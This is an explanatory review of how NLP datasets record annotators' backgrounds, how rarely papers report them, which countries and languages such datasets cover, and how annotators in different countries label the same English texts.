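# Annotator backgrounds in language datasets outside the United States and in languages other than English

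## What is annotator persona information, and why would a dataset record it?

Annotators label texts so that a program can learn from the labels or be checked against human judgement. For example, they might mark a comment, a headline or a chatbot's reply as offensive or harmless, ironic or sincere. Annotator persona information is whatever a dataset's makers record about its annotators. It usually includes age, gender and country, and sometimes politics, values, habits or experiences. Many dataset makers don't record this information, or don't publish it. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 1,603 papers in natural language processing (NLP, computing that deals with human language) and found that authors often leave out their annotators' social background.

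Leaving out information about annotators may do little harm for some tasks. Most people who know grammar will pick out the same verb in a sentence, for example. But competent people can reasonably disagree about whether a sentence is offensive or ironic. Researchers call such tasks subjective, and who did the labelling can matter a good deal in them.

### Five people and one comment

Suppose a newspaper wants an automatic filter for its comment pages and hires five people to rate old comments. One comment reads, "People who move here should live the way we do." Three of the raters grew up in the country, and the other two moved there as adults.

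| Annotator | Background | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | Grew up in the country | Not offensive |
| B | Grew up in the country | Not offensive |
| C | Grew up in the country | Not offensive |
| D | Moved there as an adult | Offensive |
| E | Moved there as an adult | Offensive |

Majority voting, the most common way to settle a disagreement, reduces the five labels to a single label of "not offensive". If the newspaper publishes only that label, the published data will have no record of the objection.

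The newspaper could publish disaggregated labels, meaning every annotator's own label. A researcher would then see that the vote was three to two, but not which people were on each side. D and E might be careless, or strict about everything. Or the newspaper could keep the vote and add a note that its team consisted of three locals and two immigrants. The researcher would then know who took part, but not how each of them answered. The researcher can see the split between locals and immigrants only if the dataset records each annotator's label and background in the same row.

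Even then, one comment proves very little, because two "offensive" labels assigned at random among five people would fall on exactly the two immigrants one time in ten. More comments would remove that doubt, but D and E may still just be easily offended. To distinguish a group's view from individual temperament, the newspaper would need many immigrants and many locals. The same person may also answer inconsistently. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four tasks.

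*Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes a real dataset similar to the example. Brexit-HS contains 1,120 English tweets about Brexit. Three Muslim immigrants to Britain labelled the tweets for hate speech, as did a comparison group of three young researchers from western backgrounds. The dataset's creators wanted to represent the views of people targeted by hate speech, but three annotators per group are too few to distinguish group differences from individual ones.

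For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 residents of the United States rate 107,620 social media comments for toxicity, with a target of five raters per comment. They chose five after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. The running average was within 10% of its final value for 37% of the comments after two ratings, and for 78% after five. In the full dataset, 85% of comments drew some disagreement. That figure overstates how often people disagree about ordinary comments, because the researchers deliberately picked more comments from the range where raters had been divided in their pilots. Raters who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic compared with those who did not, with other factors held constant.

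### Persona variables

Persona variables are the recorded facts about an annotator. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, use the term broadly to cover demographic and social facts, attitudes, behaviour, lived experience and values. When they compare datasets, they sort the variables into basic demographics (such as gender and age), attitudes (a person's own views) and behaviour (such as which media a person follows). Kumar and colleagues collected all of these, including whether a participant had been harassed online.

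Demographics are the easiest annotator information to collect, but they can miss attitudes that predict ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts, then measured their attitudes on seven scales, including racist beliefs, free speech, empathy and the belief that English has one correct form. Participants who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Black and white participants did not differ significantly on the same rating, though only 13% of participants were Black, which made the study less likely to detect a difference by race. Still, a dataset that recorded only race would have shown almost none of the link between attitudes and ratings.

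Attitude questions are often specific to a place. Sap and colleagues restricted their study to the United States because perceptions of race and political attitudes vary so much around the world. A scale that works well in Ohio may mean little in Jakarta, so someone has to adapt it or build another. Hu and Collier (2025) did something similar for Britain in *iNews*, where 291 annotators in the United Kingdom recorded their emotional responses to news posts from Facebook. The annotators first answered questions about their demographics, ideology, use of and trust in British news outlets, personality and emotional reactivity, and took a short reasoning test.

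### Four levels of record

Datasets differ in how much annotator persona information they make available, and this determines what other people can do with them. The amount available can be grouped into four levels.

At the lowest level of detail, a dataset records only each text and its label, with no information about who chose the label. A researcher can train a program on such data and score its output against the labels, but cannot know whose judgement the labels represent.

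A pool-level description summarises the annotators as a group. *Hatemoji* (2021), a dataset of hateful messages that use emoji, had three annotators, all women aged 30 to 39. The description lists their nationalities (Argentinian, British and Iraqi) and religious affiliations (Catholic, Muslim and none), and adds that one had been a target of online abuse. *TamilEmo* (2022), a dataset of emotions in Tamil comments, had nine male and seven female annotators. Most had gone to school in English although their mother tongue was Tamil, and the makers reported that they could find no transgender volunteers. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI risks across cultures, gives similar descriptions of raters in India, Korea and Singapore. Researchers can use such a summary to judge whether the pool resembles the people a system is meant for and to see who is missing. They can't use it to test whether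 background affected the labels, because the labels aren't linked to individual annotators.

Disaggregated labels with anonymous identifiers show a researcher which labels each annotator gave, but nothing else about the annotator. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. The algorithms predicted individual annotators' labels from their other labels, and the study deliberately left out demographics. It also gave each annotator a disagreement score, which is the share of the other annotators who chose a different label on each text, averaged over all the texts. In the newspaper example, D and E would score 0.75 on the comment because three of the four other annotators disagree with each of them, while A, B and C would score 0.5. The algorithms generally did worse on annotators with high scores. Researchers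 can therefore learn from anonymous labels that dissenters are hard to predict, but not whether the dissenters are mostly immigrants, women or old people.

An annotator-level record links persona variables to each annotator's own labels, as Kumar and colleagues' dataset and iNews do. Researchers can use it to compare how groups label the same texts, measure how strongly background is associated with the labels, and recalculate the combined labels for a different mix of annotators. Annotator-level records also carry the greatest privacy risk. If the *Hatemoji* team had linked nationality to each label, anyone who knew its three members could have worked out how each of them labeled the texts.

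Annotator-level records are now also useful for persona prompting of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In persona prompting, a researcher describes a person in a model's instructions and asks the model to answer as that person would. The description can include attributes such as the socio-demographics, attitudes and behaviours listed in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026). An annotator-level record provides both the description and the person's real answer, so the researcher can compare the model's answer with the real one.

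### The case for keeping labels and backgrounds together

Perspectivism is the idea that disagreement among annotators is worth keeping. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, proposed it as an alternative to the "gold standard", a dataset with one official answer per item. In the weak version they describe, dataset makers gather many opinions but may reduce them to one label in the end. In the strong version, dataset makers keep all the labels and use them in training and testing. A weakly perspectivist project can therefore consult a wide range of people and still publish only the result of a vote.

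Basile and colleagues did not confine the argument to matters of taste. Among their examples are medical ones, such as the grading of ovarian cancer slides, where agreement between raters in one study reached a kappa of only 0.25. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

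In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) examined whom the majority vote represents. They reanalysed three datasets covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions, and computed the kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority label on the texts that annotator had seen. For disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, around a third of the 1,481 annotators agreed with the majority about as poorly. Prabhakaran and colleagues grant that some of them may have been careless. But each annotator's own label counted towards the majority, which raises agreement, so these annotators probably disagreed with the others more than their kappas suggest.

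The evidence about social groups is thinner because only the sentiment dataset included annotators' backgrounds. White annotators agreed with the majority at an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators at 0.37. The gap was statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. In these data, the majority vote represented many individuals poorly, and it represented Black annotators slightly less well than White annotators. Taken alone, this result supports releasing individual labels more strongly than it supports releasing backgrounds. But researchers needed the backgrounds to find out that the group difference was small, and they can't assume that the gap would also be small for hate speech.

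Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore recommended that dataset makers release each annotator's labels, preferably in anonymous form, add socio-demographic information where they can do so responsibly, and document how they recruited annotators and assigned work to them. The paper's four-step scale of openness differs slightly from the one above. It has no step for pool-level descriptions, and it has a separate step for datasets that publish the share of annotators who chose each label.

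One objection to recording annotators' backgrounds, which Frenda and colleagues draw from work by Röttger and colleagues, concerns annotation meant to apply a fixed rule, such as a platform's written policy on threats. In that setting, a dissenting label is often just a mistake, and the annotator's background at most helps explain it. Xu and Jurgens worry that a program that learns how "women" or "Muslims" label texts may ignore differences within those groups and treat a group average as a fact about each member, an error known as the ecological fallacy. They also note that people who share such details give up some privacy and may be misrepresented. These are reasons to collect and use the records carefully, but they don't justify relying on a majority vote, which also misrepresents people and keeps no record of having done so.

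### Language and country

A dataset can be international in the language of its texts or in the country of its annotators, and the two are easy to confuse. *GoEmotions* (2020), which supplied the emotion labels in Prabhakaran and colleagues' analysis, is international only by country, because it consists of English Reddit comments rated by native English speakers from India. iNews is also international only by country, with British raters and British news posts, although Xu and Jurgens list it as multilingual. If a firm in Texas paid local residents to rate Spanish tweets, the dataset would be international only by language. *TamilEmo* has Tamil comments and Tamil-speaking volunteers from universities and colleges, but it describes its annotators only as a group.

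If people in India and the United States rate the same English comment, any difference in their ratings comes from the people or from how they read English. If Indians rate Tamil comments and Americans rate English ones, the texts differ too, so we can't tell how much of the difference in ratings comes from the texts and how much from the annotators.

In 2024, datasets with annotator-level records appeared to be mostly American and in English. Hu and Collier's study of the persona effect compared ten labelling tasks, all in English. In seven, the annotators came entirely or mostly from the United States, or from the United States and Canada. Hu and Collier reported in their limitations section that the vast majority of available datasets with persona variables came from the United States and had questions suited mainly to that country. To the best of their knowledge, no public dataset recorded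 such variables in any language other than English.

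## How many datasets say who labelled them, and which countries and languages do they cover?

No one has an exact count of the datasets that describe their annotators. Two published lists together name 27 datasets that keep each annotator's labels and report something about the annotators, and at least 22 are in English. In a large sample of papers from 2022 to 2025, more than nine in ten annotation tasks were reported without the annotators' ages or genders.

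### How often do authors describe their annotators?

The broadest evidence is an audit that Kunilovskaya and colleagues published in June 2026. They took papers from 2018 to 2025 in five conferences and a journal linked to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in the field. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", found 1,995 candidate papers, and kept the 1,603 that described annotation by people. Because one paper can contain several rounds of annotation, they counted tasks, and found 2,667. A task is one set of instructions applied to one set of data, so labelling tweets for sentiment and then labelling the same tweets for stance under new instructions counts as two tasks.

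Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, read the papers and coded each task in 26 categories. To check its work, 12 researchers coded 72 tasks in 41 other papers. At least two people coded each paper independently, and the team then settled their disagreements. The model's answers matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time and the individual answers people gave before any discussion 74.8% of the time. Two people working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time.

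The model did better on the annotators' personal details. Its coding matched the researchers' for age in 96.9% of the tasks compared, for gender in the same share, and for country of residence in 89.1%. None of the hand-coded tasks reported political orientation, so the check didn't test whether the model would have detected it.

The table gives the share of tasks for which authors reported each detail, with the number of tasks in brackets.

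| Detail about the annotators | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% (6) | 7.3% (138) |
| Gender | 1.0% (8) | 8.3% (157) |
| Country of origin | 0.5% (4) | 2.9% (56) |
| Country of residence | 11.9% (91) | 14.7% (280) |
| Political orientation | 0.1% (1) | 0.7% (14) |

Reporting of age rose from almost nothing to about one task in 14, and reporting of gender rose from almost nothing to about one in 12. The rise for country of residence was not statistically significant. The country figures also overstate reporting, because the model counted indirect hints, such as a mention that the annotators taught at an American university.

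Authors reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks and how many items the annotators labelled for 86.0%, but they reported the annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0%. Without that information, it is hard to judge labels in any language.

Papers on tasks such as hate speech and humour, where the annotators' background matters most, reported demographics only a little more often, and fewer than 35% of them stated whether the annotators were native speakers.

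These percentages probably overstate how many datasets have annotator-level records. An average age for the whole group counted as reporting age, so a pool-level description like the one in *Hatemoji* would count too. Also, more than half of the tasks involved rating a program's output, which often leaves no dataset for others to use.

The percentages may also be too low, because researchers may have collected details that their papers do not report. Under the model's instructions, "no" meant only that the paper did not give the detail. Authors may have asked annotators their age and kept the answers private, or included them in the data files but not in the paper. Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore treat missing details as a lack of transparency and draw no conclusion about what researchers did. They also warn against pressing authors to collect sensitive facts that a task does not need.

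The team compared its sample with 3,000 randomly chosen papers from the same venues and years. Where the two samples differed significantly, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points, larger than several of the rates in the table. Papers that mention annotators in the title or abstract may also describe them more fully than other papers, so the true rates could be lower.

The audit's most serious gap for this question is that it does not record each dataset's language, so it can't show whether the makers of Hindi or Arabic datasets describe their annotators more or less often than the makers of English ones. It also leaves out LREC, a large conference on language resources, because its authors have their own reporting habits. LREC is a likely place to find well-documented datasets.

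### Did the 2022 checklist help?

In 2022 the ACL introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist to ask authors to reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. Every rate in the table above is higher after 2022, but comparing two periods can't separate the checklist's effect from a trend that had already begun.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore gave each task a score, the number of details reported divided by the number that applied to it. They fitted a trend to the scores before 2022, extended it, and compared it with the later scores. Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, made a modest jump in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. The team found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement.

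One possible explanation is that the checklist formalized habits that were already spreading. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had a similar checklist in 2021, and the ACL based its own on that one. Another is that papers evaluating language models, which report less about annotators, had become more common and lowered the average. This is probably not the full explanation, because scores flattened at about the same time for papers that built datasets.

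The checklist may still have made standards more consistent. Two of the three largest conferences started well behind the third, and the gap narrowed. But the score is only a rough guide to annotators' backgrounds. It covers up to 21 details, most of them about procedure, and it includes age, gender, country and politics only for subjective tasks.

### Two lists of datasets

Lists of individual datasets can be counted by country and language, which the audit doesn't allow. In 2024, Hu and Collier compared ten English tasks from eight datasets. The breakdown below sorts those tasks by where the annotators lived.

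| Annotators' location | Tasks | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| United States only | 5 | 125,950 |
| Mostly United States | 1 | 9,740 |
| United States and Canada | 1 | 35,504 |
| Ireland, United Kingdom, United States, India and Australia | 1 | 2,994 |
| 87 countries | 2 | 590 |

Three of the ten tasks reached beyond North America, but they contain only about 2% of the texts. They account for about 4% of the labels, estimated by multiplying the number of texts by the average number of annotators per text. Some of those labels come from annotators in the United States, which is one of the countries in the five-country dataset. The two tasks with the widest reach, both from the NLPositionality dataset, relied on volunteers, and much of the volunteers' background information is missing.

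The 2026 survey by Xu and Jurgens has a longer list of 24 datasets with individual labels and some information about the annotators. It lists 18 as English, one as Arabic, one as Indonesian and four as multilingual. At least one entry is wrong, because iNews is listed as multilingual but is in English. Someone may have misread the word "multimodal" (combining text with other media such as images) in its title.

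The survey's multilingual label for D3CODE, a dataset about offensive language, is doubtful. The entry reads "Multiling. (21 countries)" and lists no languages. The dataset's title mentions cultures but not languages, so it may well consist of English texts rated in 21 countries. The other two multilingual labels look correct. MultiPICo, a collection about irony, has "multilingual" in its title, and the entry for the Community Alignment Dataset, which compares chatbot replies, lists English, French, Italian, Hindi and Portuguese.

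| Language of the texts | Published labels | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| English | 18 | 19 |
| Arabic | 1 | 1 |
| Indonesian | 1 | 1 |
| Several languages | 4 | 2 |
| Uncertain (D3CODE) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 24 |

Four or five of the 24 datasets therefore contain texts in a language other than English. Hu and Collier could find none in 2024. ArMIS, the Arabic dataset about misogyny and sexism, dates from 2022, so even a careful search can evidently miss such datasets.

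The survey has no column for country, but its notes on each dataset allow a partial count. Ten of the 24 datasets record the annotators' country or nationality. At least four of the English datasets drew on people from several countries: EPIC (the five-country irony dataset in the table above), NLPositionality, CREHate (hate speech, five countries) and PRISM (conversations with chatbots, 75 countries). So researchers have widened the range of countries partly by asking more people to rate English texts, while texts in other languages remain rare.

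Twenty datasets on the list record age, but only eight record anything about politics. Of those eight, the only one in a language other than English is IndoToxic2024, which covers Indonesian hate speech and records annotators' presidential vote. ArMIS records only religious beliefs and gender. Researchers who want to compare the effect of political attitudes across languages therefore have almost no data.

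The two lists have 32 entries but cover 27 datasets, because five appear in both. The longer, newer list omits three English datasets that are in the shorter one, so neither list is complete.

According to Xu and Jurgens, an earlier survey by Frenda and colleagues also found that only a few dataset makers had described their annotators. Frenda and colleagues gathered 40 publications through a public appeal, two competitions on learning from disagreement, and the first workshop on perspectivism. They kept 37, a mixture of datasets and studies of method.

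### Which countries do datasets represent?

A list of 27 datasets is too short to show which parts of the world are missing. In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) counted datasets of every kind, including those whose makers recorded nothing about annotators. They started with 119,963 entries in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, and used language models to find papers that introduced, extended or compiled a dataset.

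When people checked 400 of the first results, they found many errors. For example, the software had assigned one dataset to the United States because its authors worked at the University of Pittsburgh. The team tightened its rules, processed the whole collection again, and ended with 13,462 dataset records. Each record is one paper's contribution, so two papers about versions of the same dataset produce two records.

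For each record, the team looked for the represented country, meaning the country whose people or texts the dataset covers. They called it explicit only if the paper tied the dataset's content, participants, sources or collection to a country. The country was explicit in 2,447 records (18.2%). Including plausible inferences, such as Egypt for a dataset in Egyptian Arabic, raised the share to 26.0%.

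Part of the shortfall arises because the software missed countries that people found. The team also built a collection by hand, and 181 of the datasets found in both collections had explicit evidence of a country in the hand-built one. The software identified a country for only 87 of these, though 94.7% of its country assignments matched the curators'. The 18.2% is therefore a cautious minimum, but even the human auditors could find no country for many datasets.

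The explicit records cover 158 of 197 countries, leaving 39 with none. Another 82 countries have between one and ten records. A country with no records may still have datasets, because those that appear only on sharing sites, government portals or community archives never enter the ACL Anthology. In their hand-built collection, Nwatu and colleagues found explicit evidence for 192 of the 197 countries.

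The United States has the most records, with 631, followed by China with 368 and India with 233. About 26% of the records with an explicit country cover the United States, a much smaller share than in Hu and Collier's list. Datasets in general seem more international than the small group that records annotators' backgrounds.

But the true American share is probably above 26%. English appears in 70.7% of the records with no country, compared with 49.9% of those with an explicit one, and some of the English datasets with no country are presumably American.

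Annotators also do not necessarily live in the represented country. As an example of thorough reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce the description of annotators from a dataset of online attacks that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) built from Singaporean social media. Of the 14 annotators, 11 were Indonesian, two were Malaysian and one declined to say. All lived mainly in their own countries. Under AtlasNLP's rules, the texts alone would make Singapore a represented country, although none of the 13 annotators who gave a nationality lived mainly there.

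### Who produces the datasets?

Nwatu and colleagues also recorded the producer country, which is where the makers' institutions are. They compared the two for 62 countries with enough data. In 39 of the 62, institutions elsewhere produced most of the records about the country, with no local institution among the makers. (These are not the 39 countries without records.)

| Represented country | Records | Share with a local institution among the makers |
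|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 28 | 79% |
| China | 364 | 75% |
| United States | 620 | 60% |
| India | 227 | 54% |
| Brazil | 70 | 39% |
| Nigeria | 37 | 22% |
| Russia | 50 | 14% |
| Egypt | 55 | 11% |

Dataset production is more concentrated in a few countries than dataset coverage is. To measure this, the team paired each country that produced a record with each country the record represents, so a dataset about three countries made by institutions in two would yield six pairs. American institutions account for 21.3% of all pairs, and the ten largest producer countries for 61%. Only about a quarter of the American pairs are about the United States, so American institutions also supply a good deal of the data about other places.

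This pattern matters for persona variables because a team with no local member has to find out from someone else which questions suit the place. It doesn't make datasets from outside institutions worse. Many projects are collaborations, and an Egyptian researcher at a British university counts as British here.

High-income countries have a much higher median number of records than the other income groups. The number of records also correlates with the number of universities in a country (0.65 on logarithmic scales). The paper does not claim that one causes the other, and populous countries are likely to have more universities and more records. Countries with similar research capacity can still differ greatly in coverage.

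Even well-covered countries lack data for many purposes. A country can have plenty of translation data, for example, but none on how its people judge insults. Nwatu and colleagues sorted the records into 30 kinds of task, such as translation, question answering and sentiment analysis, and found no explicit record for 79.2% of the possible country-task pairs.

### Why is language a poor guide to country?

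Dataset makers usually state the language of their texts, which can help identify the country. This works fairly well for Chinese, since China accounts for 89.2% of the country links among Chinese-language records. It works much less well for languages that many countries share. Brazil and Portugal together account for about 69% of the links for Portuguese, and France, Switzerland and Canada for about 63% of those for French. The United States, the United Kingdom and India account for about half of those for English.

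Nwatu and colleagues never treated language alone as explicit evidence of a country. A dataset labelled "Spanish" might cover only Spain or only Mexico, so counting it for every Spanish-speaking country would make coverage look much wider than it is. For languages as widespread as English, Arabic or Swahili, they did not even infer a country from the language alone.

Annotators' countries matter as well as their languages, because people who share a language can live under different rules and have different ideas of what is acceptable. *HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) compared the laws of 14 countries and found that only 43% regulated online hate speech. Such laws may partly shape what an annotator counts as hate speech, but readers can't tell from a language label which laws the annotator lives under.

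### Why does no source give a total?

Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted annotation tasks and noted what the authors reported about the annotators, but not the language. Nwatu and colleagues noted the languages and countries of the dataset records they counted, but nothing about the annotators' backgrounds, so neither source can be used to find how many Portuguese datasets, for example, record their annotators' ages.

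The lists combine the two kinds of information, but their compilers did not set out to find everything. Xu and Jurgens state that their survey is not exhaustive. They searched for English phrases such as "annotator disagreement" and gave priority to well-known venues. Such a search could easily miss a dataset described in Korean or without the vocabulary of disagreement. Hu and Collier did not find ArMIS, which suggests that datasets are missed in practice.

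Going by the references in Xu and Jurgens, only nine of their 24 datasets appeared in the conferences and the journal that the audit covers. The rest came out in workshops, other journals and conferences, or as preprints. ArMIS, the only Arabic dataset among the 24, appeared at LREC, which the audit leaves out.

The total also depends on how much information about annotators a dataset must include to be counted. Some datasets record a dozen facts about each annotator and others only one or two. One on the list, from Google, sorts its raters into three pools (African American, LGBTQ and a US control group). The total would be much smaller if it included only datasets that give the age, gender and country of every annotator, rather than all those that give any single fact.

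Researchers could get closer to a total by matching the audit and AtlasNLP paper by paper, since both teams released their data and drew on the ACL Anthology. This would identify the languages and countries for the tasks whose papers describe their annotators. Someone would still have to open each dataset to check whether it links those descriptions to individual labels.

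## Do people in different countries label the same English text differently?

People in different countries do label the same English text differently, though the difference is often smaller than the headline figures suggest. In a comparison of hate speech labels from five countries, the majority labels of two countries differed on an average of 21% of posts, but panels drawn at random from all five countries also differed on about 19%. Some pairs of countries differed much more, which may be partly due to how researchers recruited the annotators.

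Four research teams have had people in several countries label the same English texts. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked whether social media posts were hateful, producing the CREHate dataset. In *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues asked whether replies on Twitter and Reddit were ironic. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) had volunteers relabel texts from two existing datasets, one about hate speech and the other about whether actions are socially acceptable. For *D3CODE* (2024), Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz, Dylan Baker and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran collected ratings of offensiveness. The comments in *D3CODE* are in English, although Xu and Jurgens list the dataset as multilingual. Counting it as English brings the number of English datasets in their list to 20 of 24.

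| Dataset | Texts | Annotators | Recruitment | Labels per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREHate | 1,580 posts | 1,061 in 5 countries | Paid, through three platforms | 25 (5 per country) |
| EPIC | 3,000 exchanges | 74 from 5 countries | Paid, through one platform | 4.7 (about 1 per country) |
| NLPositionality | 600 statements and posts | 1,096 in 87 countries | Unpaid volunteers | About 38 for acceptability, 17 for hate speech |
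| *D3CODE* | Over 4,500 comments | Over 4,000 in 21 countries | Paid, screened for English | At least 24 (3 per region) |

All four datasets record annotators' gender and country, but their other variables differ. EPIC adds age group, ethnicity, and whether the person was a student or had a job. CREHate covers race and education, among other things. Santy and colleagues asked about age, education, ethnicity, religion and native language. Davani and colleagues measured six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity.

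### How much of the disagreement is national?

Lee and colleagues combined 980 posts from an older dataset that mainly reflects North America with 150 posts from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. To find the new posts, they asked people in each country which groups were often targets of hate and which words referred to them, then searched for those words on Reddit and in the comments under YouTube news videos.

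Annotators had to be nationals of the country, live there and have spent most of their lives there. Five people from each country labelled every post as hate or non-hate, and the majority's choice became that country's label for the post.

All five countries had the same label for 56.2% of the posts. Nationality may not explain all the disagreement on the rest, because small panels disagree for many other reasons. To measure how much they do, Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 labels for each post, drew two random panels of five, and compared the panels' majority labels, repeating this 100,000 times.

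| Panels compared | Posts with the same majority label |
|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | 83.7% |
| United States and Britain | About 82% |
| Two random panels | About 81% |
| Average pair of countries | 78.8% |
| Britain and Singapore | About 77% |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% |

On average, pairs of countries agreed on the label for a post about two percentage points less often than random panels did. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because the random results varied little (a standard deviation of 0.8 points). Still, most of the disagreement between two countries would have arisen without any national difference.

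The five countries were unanimous on 56.2% of posts, split four to one on 25.5%, and split three to two on the rest. Five random panels with the same ratio of four-to-one to three-to-two splits would be unanimous on about 61% of posts, so the 56.2% looks less dramatic by comparison.

The random panels are an imperfect baseline because each one mixes countries and so includes some national differences. Two separate panels from the same country would be a better baseline, but that would require ten labels per post from each country, and CREHate has only five. With that baseline, the national effect would probably be somewhat larger than two points.

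### Why does Singapore stand out?

The two pairs of countries with the lowest agreement both include Singapore. Lee and colleagues point to culture as an explanation. They found a correlation of −0.66 between label agreement and an index of the distance between two countries' cultural norms, meaning that agreement tended to be lower when the distance was greater. This result rests on only ten pairs of countries, and each country appears in four of them, so one unusual country can strongly influence it.

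The team also recruited the Singaporeans through a different platform, Tictag, while the Americans came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and everyone else came from Prolific. Every comparison with Singapore is therefore also a comparison between platforms. Changing platforms doesn't always lower agreement, since British and American labels matched more often than those of random panels despite coming from different platforms. But Tictag users may differ from users of the other two platforms in ways that have nothing to do with Singapore.

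Singaporeans also agreed with each other less than people in the other countries did. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like Cohen's kappa that can handle many annotators, they scored 0.34, South Africans 0.35 and Americans 0.46. One different member could easily have changed the majority label of a closely divided panel, so that label will match other panels' labels less often, whatever the reason for the division. Singapore and South Africa had the most divided panels and the lowest agreement of any two countries, so unstable majorities may explain some of their disagreement.

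Local knowledge seems to affect labels too. One Singaporean post complained that Malays were "holier than thou". Most Australian and British annotators labelled it hate, but most Singaporean annotators did not. The labels alone can't show whether the Singaporeans understood the remark better or were more used to hearing it.

Two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 posts whose labels differed between countries and judged why they differed. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. These are the researchers' guesses at what the annotators were thinking, and the two agreed only moderately before discussion (kappa 0.56).

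### Does nationality affect who sees irony?

EPIC offers weak evidence of large national differences in recognising irony, although sarcasm contributes to disagreement in CREHate. Frenda, Pedrani and their co-authors collected 600 exchanges, each a post and a reply, from each of Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States. Half came from Twitter and half from Reddit. Annotators judged whether the reply was ironic, and each labelled about 200 exchanges drawn from all five countries.

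The team recruited native English speakers as annotators through Prolific. No one living in India was available there, so the team chose people by Indian nationality instead. The Indian annotators' labels may be some evidence about Indians abroad, but they are poor evidence about people in India.

Frenda and colleagues measured each annotator's agreement with the majority label. The average kappa was 0.413 for Indian annotators and 0.500 for Irish annotators. If the two groups were alike, a difference this large would arise about 6% of the time (p = 0.062). Five countries can be paired in ten ways, so one such result would not be surprising even if annotators from all five were alike.

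The team also reports a significant difference by ethnicity, with an average kappa of 0.414 for Asian annotators and 0.493 for White ones (p = 0.026). But only 18 annotators were Asian, and most of them were probably the 15 Indians, so this is likely to be nearly the same finding as the difference by country.

The team also trained a separate program on the labels from each country and compared the programs' predictions for texts they had not seen.

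| Labels used to train the two programs | Matching predictions |
|---|---|
| Indian and Australian | 97% |
| American and Australian | 96% |
| Indian and British | 89% |
| Irish and British | 88% |
| Women's and men's | 85% |
| Baby boomers' and Generation Y's | 71% |

The programs for Ireland and Britain differed more than those for any other two countries, although the two are neighbours and share much of their culture. Lee and colleagues' cultural distances would predict the opposite. The programs also differed more by gender than by country. The generational figure means little because only three annotators were baby boomers.

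All these percentages reflect both differences between people and chance effects in training. Each country's program was trained on fewer than 1,400 exchanges, most of which had only one or two labels from that country. With so few labels, EPIC can show only whether Indians tend to side with the majority across many replies, not whether five Indians would label a particular reply differently from five Irish people. Nationality explains little of the variation between individual labels in EPIC, as a later section discusses.

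### Do existing labels favour Western annotators?

Santy and colleagues studied whose judgements existing labels resembled. They chose 300 statements from Social Chemistry, a dataset about acceptable behaviour whose annotators were largely American, and 300 posts from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset whose annotators were mostly British. They favoured texts that people were likely to disagree about.

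The new annotators were volunteers on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. In return, they saw how their answers compared with those of an AI system and of people like them.

The team sorted countries into nine clusters and averaged each cluster's ratings of each text. It then calculated the correlation between those averages and the original labels, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

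| Where annotators had lived longest | Acceptability: ratings | Acceptability: correlation | Hate speech: ratings | Hate speech: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 4,025 | 0.70 |
| Confucian countries (East Asia) | 528 | 0.75 | 154 | 0.47 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 54 | 0.38 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 387 | 0.40 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 183 | 0.32 |
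| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 116 | 0.34 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 139 | 0.36 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 234 | 0.39 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 65 | 0.39 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models agree most with Western, White, college-educated and younger people, but "English-speaking" fits the table better than "Western". On acceptability, East Asian and Baltic volunteers agreed more closely with the original labels than volunteers from Protestant or Catholic Europe did.

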